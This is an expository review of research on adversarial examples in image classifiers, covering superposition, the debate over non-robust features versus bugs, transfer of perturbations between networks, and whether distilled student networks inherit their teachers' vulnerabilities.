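In feature averaging, one neuron combines several features. Superposition is a more general form of overlap, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly changes how strongly others appear to be present. This usually works because most features are absent from most inputs, so few interfere at once. Standard training lowers the average loss, so it leaves in place overlaps that rarely matter, even though an attacker can make many of them matter at the same time.

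The smallest useful case has three features in a layer with two dimensions. Spread as evenly as possible, their directions are 120° apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0),\qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

If the features are present in amounts $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer's activation is $h = a_1f_1 + a_2f_2 + a_3f_3$. The next layer measures feature 2 by projecting $h$ onto $f_2$, which gives

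$$f_2^\top h = a_2 - \tfrac12 a_1 - \tfrac12 a_3 .$$

When only feature 2 is present, with $a_2 = 1$, the measurement is 1. Adding 0.2 of feature 1 lowers it to 0.9, and adding 0.2 of feature 3 as well lowers it to 0.8, although $a_2$ has not changed.

The most efficient attack changes all three amounts at once. A perturbation of length $r$ can move the measurement by $\sqrt{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14}\;r = 1.22\,r$, compared with $r$ if each feature had its own dimension. For evenly spread features, the factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt5$, or 2.24. In that case, four-fifths of the best perturbation's squared length lies on features other than the target. Such an attack looks like noise because it combines many unrelated features.

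### The evidence for superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence that this overlap is a cause of adversarial examples. One is a theoretical argument that superposition could explain the main facts about adversarial examples, including why perturbations look like noise and why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, since a network with less overlap can represent fewer features.

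Another line of evidence comes from toy models that Elhage and others introduced in 2022. The model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

When each feature is usually zero, training packs more of them into the 20 units. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models on data whose features ranged from always active to active 10% of the time. They attacked each model with perturbations 10% as long as a typical input, chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs, which interfere little because the ReLU removes negative values. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, so this experiment alone does not fully isolate the effect of superposition.

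In the reverse experiment, they trained the same toy models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For any data set, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, features overlapped about half as much in the robust model. But many robust models were more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

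The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, either in the standard way or adversarially with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 or 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of items in a large learned dictionary. Superposition should make this harder. With the same number of items allowed, the reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks.

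They also counted the dictionary items that adversarial images activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 items on average, images from a one-step attack activated 128, and images from an iterated attack activated 351. In earlier stages, the iterated attack raised the count by only about 10% to 40%.

The ResNet18 results do not show that superposition makes a real classifier vulnerable. Adversarial training changed both robustness and reconstruction error, but nobody has reduced superposition in a real network and measured whether it becomes more robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and say that other causes could also contribute. Reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure of superposition, because a robust network may discard information and use fewer directions in each layer, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if overlap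 stayed the same. The extra active items are consistent with interference, but an autoencoder trained on clean images might need more items for any unusual input. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

### Dropped features

Elimadi (August 2026) proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. He used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as dropped when its weights were close to zero. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard models did, and the dropped features generally interfered more with the others.

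To find out which features disappeared, Elimadi made a data set with 30 robust features, multiplied by 6, and 70 non-robust ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

This would connect superposition with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's design produces much of its result. The non-robust features are simply the small ones. At the highest level of sparsity, the attack budget is about 0.9 and a non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker has several times the budget needed to overwrite it. Dropping such a feature barely raises the model's loss, because the loss is the squared reconstruction error and a feature 30 times smaller contributes about 900 times less to it. The model also has no labels to predict, so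 the experiment cannot test whether adversarial training drops features that are small but highly predictive, which are the ones that matter in that theory. Elimadi chose the four levels of sparsity because the effect appeared there consistently, and he accepts that the explanation still needs to be tested on real networks.

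## Whether the perturbations reveal the data or only the network

An adversarial perturbation computed from one network might be a faint version of a pattern found in ordinary images, or it might reflect only that network's particular weights. Researchers can test this with a second network that was not used to compute the perturbation. They can check whether the perturbation transfers, meaning that the second network makes the same mistake. They can also train the second network on the altered images and see whether it learns anything about ordinary ones.

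### What each explanation predicts

If the sensitivity is left over from random starting weights, a perturbation made for one network should have little effect on another, and training on such perturbations should not help on the test set. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs and data confined to 100 dimensions, each network keeps its own random weights in the other 2,972. Two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{2972}$, or 0.018. A perturbation along one network's leftover weights therefore moves another network's output by only about 2% as much. Training on such perturbations with the attacker's labels would teach the second network to detect a direction that never varies in ordinary images.

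Goodfellow and colleagues expected the perturbations to transfer between networks because they thought that near-linear networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that Goodfellow's group worked with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that Liu and others found in 2017 that this explanation did not hold for ImageNet networks.

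If the perturbations consist of non-robust features, they should transfer to other networks, and a network trained on the relabelled images should classify ordinary images well. A perturbation that causes one network to misclassify images but gives another nothing useful to learn from would have to come from something other than non-robust features.

The view that training settles on a fragile solution also predicts transfer, but for other reasons. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, one perturbation works on every network trained on the same examples. In feature averaging, the attack adds a little of every cluster centre in the other class, so it contains traces of real, robust patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggests that superposition might also predict transfer. Transfer alone is therefore good evidence against leftover random weights as the cause, but it doesn't show that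 the data contain fragile patterns.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters who were sceptical at first rebuilt the relabelling experiment independently and got it to work. The comments therefore mostly dispute what the experiment means.

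Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples that work on one network only. He trained a ResNet18 $f$ on CIFAR-10 and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting weights. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a target class $t$, his attack looks for a small perturbation that minimises

$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t) + \frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y) .$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. An ordinary attack that changes a prediction from dog to aeroplane may make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. The second term penalises this change because the blue would also push the other ten networks towards aeroplane.

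He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not among the ten. He also repeated the systematic relabelling experiment, which shifts every label to the next class in the list. The last two columns give that network's predictions on ordinary test images.

| Budget | Attack | Success on $f$ | Success on a new network | Answers with the true class | Answers with the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
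| 8/255 per value | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per value | Non-transferring | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Length 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length 2.5 | Non-transferring | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on the non-transferring examples learns the shifted labels from the visible content. These perturbations evidently carry almost no information about the classes, although they fool $f$ as reliably as the ordinary ones. Nakkiran concluded that standard attacks find features but that bugs are also abundant.

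Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that the ordinary attack must do more than leak a few faint patterns, since their own network had relied more on the fragile patterns than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's first row weakens that argument, because with a per-value budget of 8/255, a smaller network and ten attack steps, the network relied more on the visible patterns. The fragile patterns are learnable in both experiments, but whether a network relies on them more than on the visible ones depends on the set-up.

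Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely white (+1) or entirely black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel value, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate white from black even when an attacker changes every value by 0.9. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 such images to 99.9% training accuracy changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

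The wrong labels explain this. A white image and a black one are about 111 apart in Euclidean distance, but two white images differ only by noise and are about 4.5 apart. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network has to change its answer within that shorter distance, and it has to do so for about a thousand images. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The example proves that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but it doesn't show how much of the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 networks comes from overfitting.

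### Traces of robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh measured how much a network can learn from the robust features that leak into relabelled images. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten weighted sums, whose robustness can be checked exactly. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only those ten numbers per image as input.

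Trained on the randomly relabelled set, the linear model scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set, where guessing scores 10%. Goh compares this with 88% for the full network, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so robust features probably explain a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deeper network could extract more from robust features than a linear one. Trained on the systematically relabelled set, the linear model scored 6.81%, which is below guessing, so traces of robust features don't explain the full network's accuracy there.

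Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for the fragile patterns themselves. For a linear feature $a^\top x$ on data with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, scaled to unit variance, the correlation with the label under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a} .$$

He applied this to the principal directions of the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. No single direction was both useful and fragile; the high-frequency ones were the most fragile but also the least useful. He could still construct useful, fragile features in two ways. One was to add up many weak, fragile directions into a feature that predicts well, much as in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The other was to mix a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, since the mixture also meets the formal definition.

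As an example of the second case, suppose $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while $x_2$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature $(x_1 + 100x_2)/\sqrt2$ has a correlation of 0.57 with the label, but a perturbation of length 0.02 lowers it to −0.85. Goh considers it an open problem to find a definition that excludes such features.

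### The relabelling experiment as distillation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not needed. The first network produces the labels, so they contain information about that network, and a second network trained on them partly recovers it. On this reading, the experiment is an indirect form of distillation.

He tested the idea on unaltered images:

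1. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave 63.1% test accuracy.
2. He labelled all 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and threw away every correct one. That left 18,768 images, all with wrong labels.
3. He trained a new ResNet-18 on these alone. It classified 49.7% of the ordinary test set correctly.

In a more extreme version, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST digits (99.1% accuracy) and used it to label FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels reached 91.04% accuracy on MNIST digits, and 94.5% when he matched the pictures' brightness statistics to those of MNIST.

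In a third experiment he gave random labels to 32 random points in a square and trained a small network to fit them all. He then moved each point by up to 0.12 per coordinate so that the network changed its answer. A new network trained on the moved points with the wrong labels classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the original labels were random, there was no general pattern to learn, and the second network can only have recovered the first one's decision boundary.

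Engstrom and colleagues replied that the distillation explanation and their own are equivalent here. Their experiments worked even when the two networks had different architectures, so the second network can't have copied the first one's weights. It could only have learned to use similar features, and these would not help it classify new images unless they were useful features. For example, a half-trained network may label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. A second network trained on that wrong label still learns a correct association between green and frogs.

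They also rejected the idea that any large set of consistent labels is enough to reconstruct a network. Such labels can be enough for a linear classifier, but deep networks are far more flexible, and Milli and others failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Nakkiran's images are a better counterexample, because a network trained on them learned almost nothing of the first network's behaviour on ordinary images, even though their labels agree with the first network 98.6% of the time.

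The reply is convincing on the main point. Distillation describes how information reaches the second network, while Ilyas and colleagues asked where the useful information came from. The 32-point example has no useful patterns, but Wallace tested the network on the original points, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks had to classify images that neither network had trained on. Wallace still shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels isn't enough to prove that a network learned from fragile patterns, since in his first experiment a cat labelled "dog" probably looked somewhat like a dog.

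### Learning a class without seeing it

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers an explanation that does not rely on fragile patterns in the data. In a simple illustration, the images lie on a flat sheet, and the decision boundary bends around them at a small distance $\varepsilon$, passing just below the cats and just above the pictures of guacamole. An attack pushes each cat down by $2\varepsilon$ and each guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$. A new network must learn to label the moved cats "guacamole" and the moved guacamoles "cat". If its boundary also passes at distance $\varepsilon$ from its training images, it ends up in the same place as the old one, so the new network classifies the original images correctly.

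Two results don't fit this account well. Nakkiran's examples also lie just across the first network's boundary, so the account seems to predict that a network trained on them would learn to recognise ordinary images too, but such a network doesn't. The second result is in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which repeats the systematic experiment on CIFAR-10 but leaves out every picture of a cat. The images labelled "cat" are all perturbed pictures of another class, yet the trained network still recognises ordinary cats. There were no cat pictures for the boundary to bend around, so the perturbations must have carried something cat-like.

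The results for frogs provide a check. The perturbed cat images were the only ones labelled "frog", so removing them left no images with that label. The network then failed on ordinary frogs and tended to call them trucks, which was the label on the perturbed frog images.

### Other ways of learning from the same images

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns are useful for anything except classification with labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images from a standard network's features and from a robust network's features. They then trained new networks on these images in four ways:

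- ordinary classification;
- contrastive learning, which gives two altered copies of the same image similar internal codes;
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion, which removes added noise.

For the last three methods, they added a linear classifier to the internal codes. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on ordinary images and took the lowest of the four ratios, which was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features.

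The reverse direction gave similar results. One contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy with images carrying another's fragile patterns, while an ordinary classifier reached only 18.71% with the same images. Attacks also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to a learning method rather than real features.

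That is probably too strong. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and a faint pattern can correlate with the label but matter little to a network that fills in missing patches, because reconstruction error depends mostly on the large visible parts. Some of the gap also comes from the choice of attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, but a simpler one that pushed apart the codes of the clean and altered image lowered it to 33.20%. The finding still limits the original claim, because different learning methods pick out different fragile patterns and a perturbation therefore reveals the task as well as the data.

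The same paper used AutoAttack to retest the images rebuilt from a robust network. A classifier trained on them had 18.93% accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Contrastive networks trained on such images had 0.23% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. Removing fragile patterns from the data therefore gives ordinary classifiers some protection and contrastive networks almost none.

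### Entangled features and the best source of attacks

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested their claim that many fragile patterns are small parts of visible ones. They trained a network on systematically relabelled images, in which only fragile patterns point to the right class, and tested it on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust patterns should be informative. If the two kinds of pattern were unrelated, the network should do no better than guessing.

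On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where random guessing scores 11.1%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on images rebuilt from robust networks. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. The ImageNet result supports some entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 result provides almost no support for it.

Their findings about transfer are more useful here. They varied the budget used in adversarial training and measured how well an ordinary ResNet-50 classified CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from each resulting network:

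| Budget used to train the source network | 0 (standard) | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ordinary network | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |

An ordinary network apparently shares more features with a slightly robust network than with another ordinary one. Adversarial examples also transferred best to other architectures when the source network was slightly robust, with a training budget of about 1/16. The gain was slight for attacks that accept any wrong label but large for attacks aimed at a chosen label, which hardly transferred at all from ordinary networks.

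A mixture of causes would explain this. Srinivas and colleagues found that mild regularization mostly removes sensitivity in directions where the data don't vary. If that sensitivity differs from network to network, removing it leaves mainly shared patterns in the gradient. Stronger adversarial training then removes shared fragile patterns too, and transfer to ordinary networks declines.

Later comparisons agree that the source matters, but they mostly concern robust targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports, across 36 architectures, that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than those made on standard ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that robust classifiers are sensitive in similar regions of an image, while the sensitive regions of two standard classifiers, or of a standard and a robust one, have almost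 no similarity. A shared backbone network can also help attacks transfer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), it mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

### How large each share is

Some perturbations carry patterns that help classify new images, and others carry almost none, so both extreme positions are hard to defend. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportion of each kind in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

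For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design from different random seeds and averaged their outputs. They measured how far this average moved between the clean and the attacked image, and divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changes the other networks' outputs about as much as a real change of class would. A value near 0 means that the attack affects only the network it targeted, which they call an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks with a value below 0.1. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly.

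| Budget per pixel value | Standard training | Sharpness-aware | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

For a standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are bugs at the usual budget of 8/255. Nakkiran found that only 52.1% of ordinary attacks at 8/255 transfer. The two results are consistent because an attack can noticeably shift the other networks' outputs without making them choose the attacker's label.

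Bugs also seem to occupy small, isolated regions. Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to attacked images. After these changes, ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of non-transferring attacks returned to the true class. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs, but the size of the change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about 3.3/255. Adversarial training raised that size to about 13/255.

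The measure is biased towards the data explanation. All five networks have the same architecture and training images, so a fault that every ResNet-50 develops on CIFAR-10 would count as a pattern in the data. Low values identify bugs fairly well, but high values show only that the networks have something in common, which could be such a fault.

### What depends on the answer

In 2018, AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether this kind of sensitivity can be removed. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes their exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learns, meaning special inputs for which the intended labelling fails. He doubted that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, or that anyone would have a competitive method without them by the time people try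 to build human-level AI. Christiano thought that classifying every perturbed image correctly only takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. Given enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If the perturbations are mostly bugs of the kind in Nakkiran's black and white images, cleaner labels and less overfitting should remove many of them. If they are mostly useful patterns, more ordinary training will not help, because the patterns still predict the label. Adversarial training can make a network ignore them, though the network may lose accuracy.

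Progress since 2018 tends to support Christiano's view for small perturbations. Larger networks and more data have greatly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, although that accuracy has not improved since 2024. The essay also cites work by Gaziv and others, who attacked robust ImageNet classifiers with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 30. For comparison, two typical images are about 130 apart. The altered images also changed people's answers, while random changes of the same length did not. At least some attacks on those classifiers therefore exploit patterns that people also respond to.

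Yudkowsky's claim covers any input that a powerful search could find, and results for small perturbation budgets provide little evidence about that. A comment on the essay makes the related objection that adversarial training needs a definition of the allowed attacks and a correct label for each attacked input. For photographs, people can assume that a barely changed picture of a cat still shows a cat, but many other tasks lack such a rule.

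### A measurement that would separate the views

Experiments so far have either changed several things at once or, like those of Crawford and colleagues, changed only the random seed. A better test would be to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class a network assigns to each image, then try it on independent networks that each differ from that network in one respect. One group would have different starting weights, another would be trained on a separate half of the data, and a third would have a different architecture.

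Perturbations that come from leftover random weights should fail on all three groups of networks. Those that depend on particular training images should fail on networks trained on the other half, and those that depend on the architecture should fail on networks with a different one. Perturbations that reflect patterns in the data should work on all three groups, and a new network trained on them should learn to classify ordinary images. Perturbations caused by feature averaging would also work on all three groups, because feature averaging uses real cluster centres, but Goh's test with robust features could detect it.

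The copied-pixel images of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues would suit this test. If the extra vulnerability on larger images comes from the networks, the share of perturbations that survive all three changes should fall as image size increases.

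## The view that a student takes over its teacher's weaknesses

Separately trained networks already share many adversarial examples because they learn some of the same fragile patterns, so a student can share a weakness with its teacher without having inherited it. A distilled student might share even more adversarial examples with its teacher, since it learns from the teacher's outputs as well as from the data.

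The view that a student takes over its teacher's weaknesses can mean simply that the student is also sensitive to small perturbations. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) treats it as known that students of ordinarily trained teachers do not resist attacks. This is weak evidence that distillation passes the sensitivity on, because the same student would almost certainly have been sensitive without a teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the vulnerability as apparently pervasive in deep networks for vision, language and speech.

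It can also mean that the perturbations that fool the teacher fool the student too, and do so more often than they fool an independent student. Suppose that every adversarial example in a test set fools the teacher. If $F_{\text{ind}}$ is the fooling rate for the independent student and $F_{\text{dist}}$ the rate for the distilled one, then distillation has closed a share

$$\frac{F_{\text{dist}} - F_{\text{ind}}}{100\% - F_{\text{ind}}}$$

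of the gap between an unrelated network and a perfect copy. A student that inherits nothing scores 0, however fragile it is.

### Attacks made on the teacher

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* They altered 5,000 random ImageNet test images with a five-step gradient attack on the teacher, which changed its prediction on about 85% of them. They then tested students on only those successful examples, which had been made without using the students.

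They trained the distilled students in three ways, each combined with the ordinary labels:

- Output matching is ordinary distillation, here at a temperature of 4.
- Feature matching makes the activations in one intermediate layer of the student predict those in a layer of the teacher.
- Contrastive distillation makes the student's last features for an image resemble the teacher's features for the same image, and differ from the teacher's features for images of other classes.

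The table shows the fooling rates, averaged over two students per method. ResNets and VGGs are convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and compares them with each other.

| Teacher and student | Independent | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
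| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT to ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |

With a convolutional teacher, every distilled student is easier to fool than the independent student. Ojha and colleagues call this surprising because the attack uses the teacher's weights and gradients, which are never given to the student.

The effect is real but mostly small. For ResNet50 and ResNet18, distillation closes 7% to 14% of the gap. Output matching closes 11% to 20% across the three convolutional pairs. Feature matching between the two VGGs is the exception, closing 46%. Most of a student's overlap with its teacher is therefore also present in the independent student.

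The estimates are also a little rough, because the two output-matching students of ResNet50 differed by several points, which is a large part of the 7.8-point increase. The fooling rate counts any change of prediction, so it doesn't show whether the student makes the same mistake as the teacher.

The effect appeared again on CIFAR-100, with three other pairs of convolutional networks. The largest increase was in a pair with quite different designs, a Wide ResNet teacher and a ShuffleNet student. The fooling rate was 31.2% for the independent ShuffleNet, 48.6% after output matching and 62.6% after feature matching. In the other two pairs, output matching raised the rate by 7 to 9 points. A student can evidently inherit weaknesses without being a smaller version of its teacher. The effect also doesn't seem to be limited to images, since researchers reported in 2025 that distilled language models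 share weaknesses with the model they came from.

### Ruling out other explanations

To test whether distillation makes students less robust in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked the same VGG11 students with adversarial examples made on a ResNet18 that had taught none of them. These examples fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled students 70.5% to 70.7% of the time. The increase was less than 2 points, compared with 7 to 17 points for the teacher's own examples, so a general loss of robustness can explain only a small part of the larger increase.

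The distilled students in the main experiment were slightly more accurate than the independent ones. This could also explain why the teacher's examples fooled them more often, because more accurate networks might resemble one another more closely. Ojha and colleagues therefore repeated the ResNet50 attack on distilled students chosen to be about as accurate as the independent one (69.2% to 70.1%, compared with 70.0%). The teacher's examples still fooled the distilled students more often, so distillation can evidently pass on a weakness without improving accuracy.

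Two other explanations remain, and the first concerns the choice of pictures. The experiment keeps only pictures on which the attack on the teacher succeeded, which the teacher will tend to classify less securely. If the student learns to classify the same pictures less securely, any attack on them will succeed more often, even if the student has learned nothing about the direction in which the teacher is weak. The ResNet18 control doesn't exclude this, since it selects pictures that were easy to attack on a different network. A better control would apply the ResNet18's perturbations to the pictures that VGG19 classifies less securely.

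The other explanation is that the student learns what VGG19 networks have in common rather than the particular faults of its own teacher. Training two VGG19s from different random seeds, and a student from each, would test this. If each student is easier to fool with attacks made against its own teacher than with equally strong attacks made against the other teacher, then each student has learned something specific to its teacher.

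Ojha and colleagues did compare teachers in this way, but for sensitivity to colour changes. They trained one ResNet50 on images with randomly altered colours and another without, then distilled both into ResNet18s that never saw altered colours. The independent student's prediction stayed the same on 71.3% of images after a colour change. With output matching, the figure was 82.1% for students of the colour-trained teacher and 74.0% for students of the ordinary one. A student can therefore inherit its teacher's response to changes absent from the student's own training data, which makes it more plausible that it also inherits responses to adversarial changes.

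Students seem to pick up a teacher's ordinary mistakes more readily than its correct behaviour. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis found that, on unmodified test data, students often agreed with their teachers barely more than controls did. Where agreement did rise clearly, it usually rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. We would expect some of this imbalance, because networks trained on the same labels already agree on most of the inputs the teacher gets right and have little room to agree more.

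### Why the vision transformer is different

The ViT teacher passed on almost none of its weaknesses. Its students' fooling rates stayed within 2 percentage points of the independent student's 21.9%, although this pair had more room for an increase than any other.

A weak training signal can't be the reason. In the ViT experiment, the output-matching term had a fifth of the label term's weight. It had only a ninth in the experiment with VGG19 and ResNet18, yet that student's fooling rate rose by 7 points.

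Ojha and colleagues suggest that the two architectures solve the task too differently. They compared internal activations in several layers, using a second transformer, Swin, as the teacher. A ResNet18 distilled from Swin had activations no closer to Swin's than an independent ResNet18 did, except at the output layer, where training forced them to match. When the teacher was ResNet50, the internal layers also became more similar. A convolutional student can apparently reproduce a transformer's answers using its own kind of features, in which case it keeps its own weak directions.

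The experiment covers only one transformer and one convolutional student. It doesn't show whether a transformer would pass its weaknesses to another transformer.

### The explanation from decision boundaries

Ojha and colleagues argue that a student inherits weaknesses by copying the position of its teacher's decision boundary. A label shows only which side of the boundary a picture is on, while the teacher's probabilities also indicate how far it is from the boundary. A student that matches these distances for many pictures must place its own boundary in nearly the same position, so it has the same nearby errors.

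For linear classifiers, the argument is exact. Suppose the teacher computes $x_1 + 3x_2 - 2$ and chooses the positive class when the result is above zero. Its outputs at the examples $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are $-2$, $-1$ and $1$. Many classifiers give the same labels on these examples, including $x_2 - 0.5$. But if the student has to match the outputs themselves, the first example fixes its bias at $-2$, and the other two fix its weights at 1 and 3. It therefore has the teacher's gradient, $(1,3)$, and the same worst perturbation. In general, it takes $m+1$ affinely independent examples to determine a linear classifier with $m$ inputs in this way.

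The argument is weaker for deep networks for two reasons. First, a network's output is not a reliable measure of distance to the boundary. A large output can mean either that the boundary is far away or that the output changes steeply, and standard networks are often confident about pictures very close to a boundary. Second, an attacker needs to know the direction of the boundary, and even a correct distance shows only that the boundary touches a sphere of that radius somewhere around the picture.

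An earlier experiment measured distance and direction separately. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, attacked the teacher and the student from the same CIFAR-10 test picture towards the same wrong class. If $\delta_t$ and $\delta_s$ are the perturbations that just cross each network's boundary, the two measures of similarity are

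$$\frac{\min(\|\delta_t\|,\|\delta_s\|)}{\max(\|\delta_t\|,\|\delta_s\|)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\delta_t^\top\delta_s}{\|\delta_t\|\,\|\delta_s\|} ,$$

each averaged over pictures and target classes. The left one compares the distances, and the right one is the cosine of the angle between the directions.

Compared with training on labels alone, ordinary output matching mainly made the student's distances to the boundary more similar to the teacher's and hardly changed the directions. The boundary account is therefore about half right, because the student learns roughly how close its teacher's boundary is but not much about which direction it lies in.

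This fits the modest inheritance on ImageNet. To first order, a perturbation of fixed length whose cosine with the student's gradient is $c$ raises the student's loss by $c$ times as much as the best perturbation would. If distillation raised $c$ from 0.10 to 0.12, for example, the teacher's attack would increase the student's loss by a fifth more, although the two directions would still be nearly perpendicular. The similar distances could also add to the fooling rate, because the teacher and student have low confidence on some of the same pictures.

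Heo and colleagues also transferred the direction, but they had to change the training data. They attacked the teacher during distillation, collected points just across its boundary, and trained the student to match the teacher's outputs there too. Both kinds of similarity increased, and the student's accuracy rose slightly, from 86.66% to 87.32% for the smallest network.

Ojha and colleagues tested their explanation on handwritten digits. They trained the teacher on plain grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto patches of photographs, but trained the students only on the plain grey ones. To compare two networks' decision boundaries, they drew a plane through three random images and measured how much the networks' class regions overlapped on it, with a score of 1 meaning identical regions.

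| Test images | Independent | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
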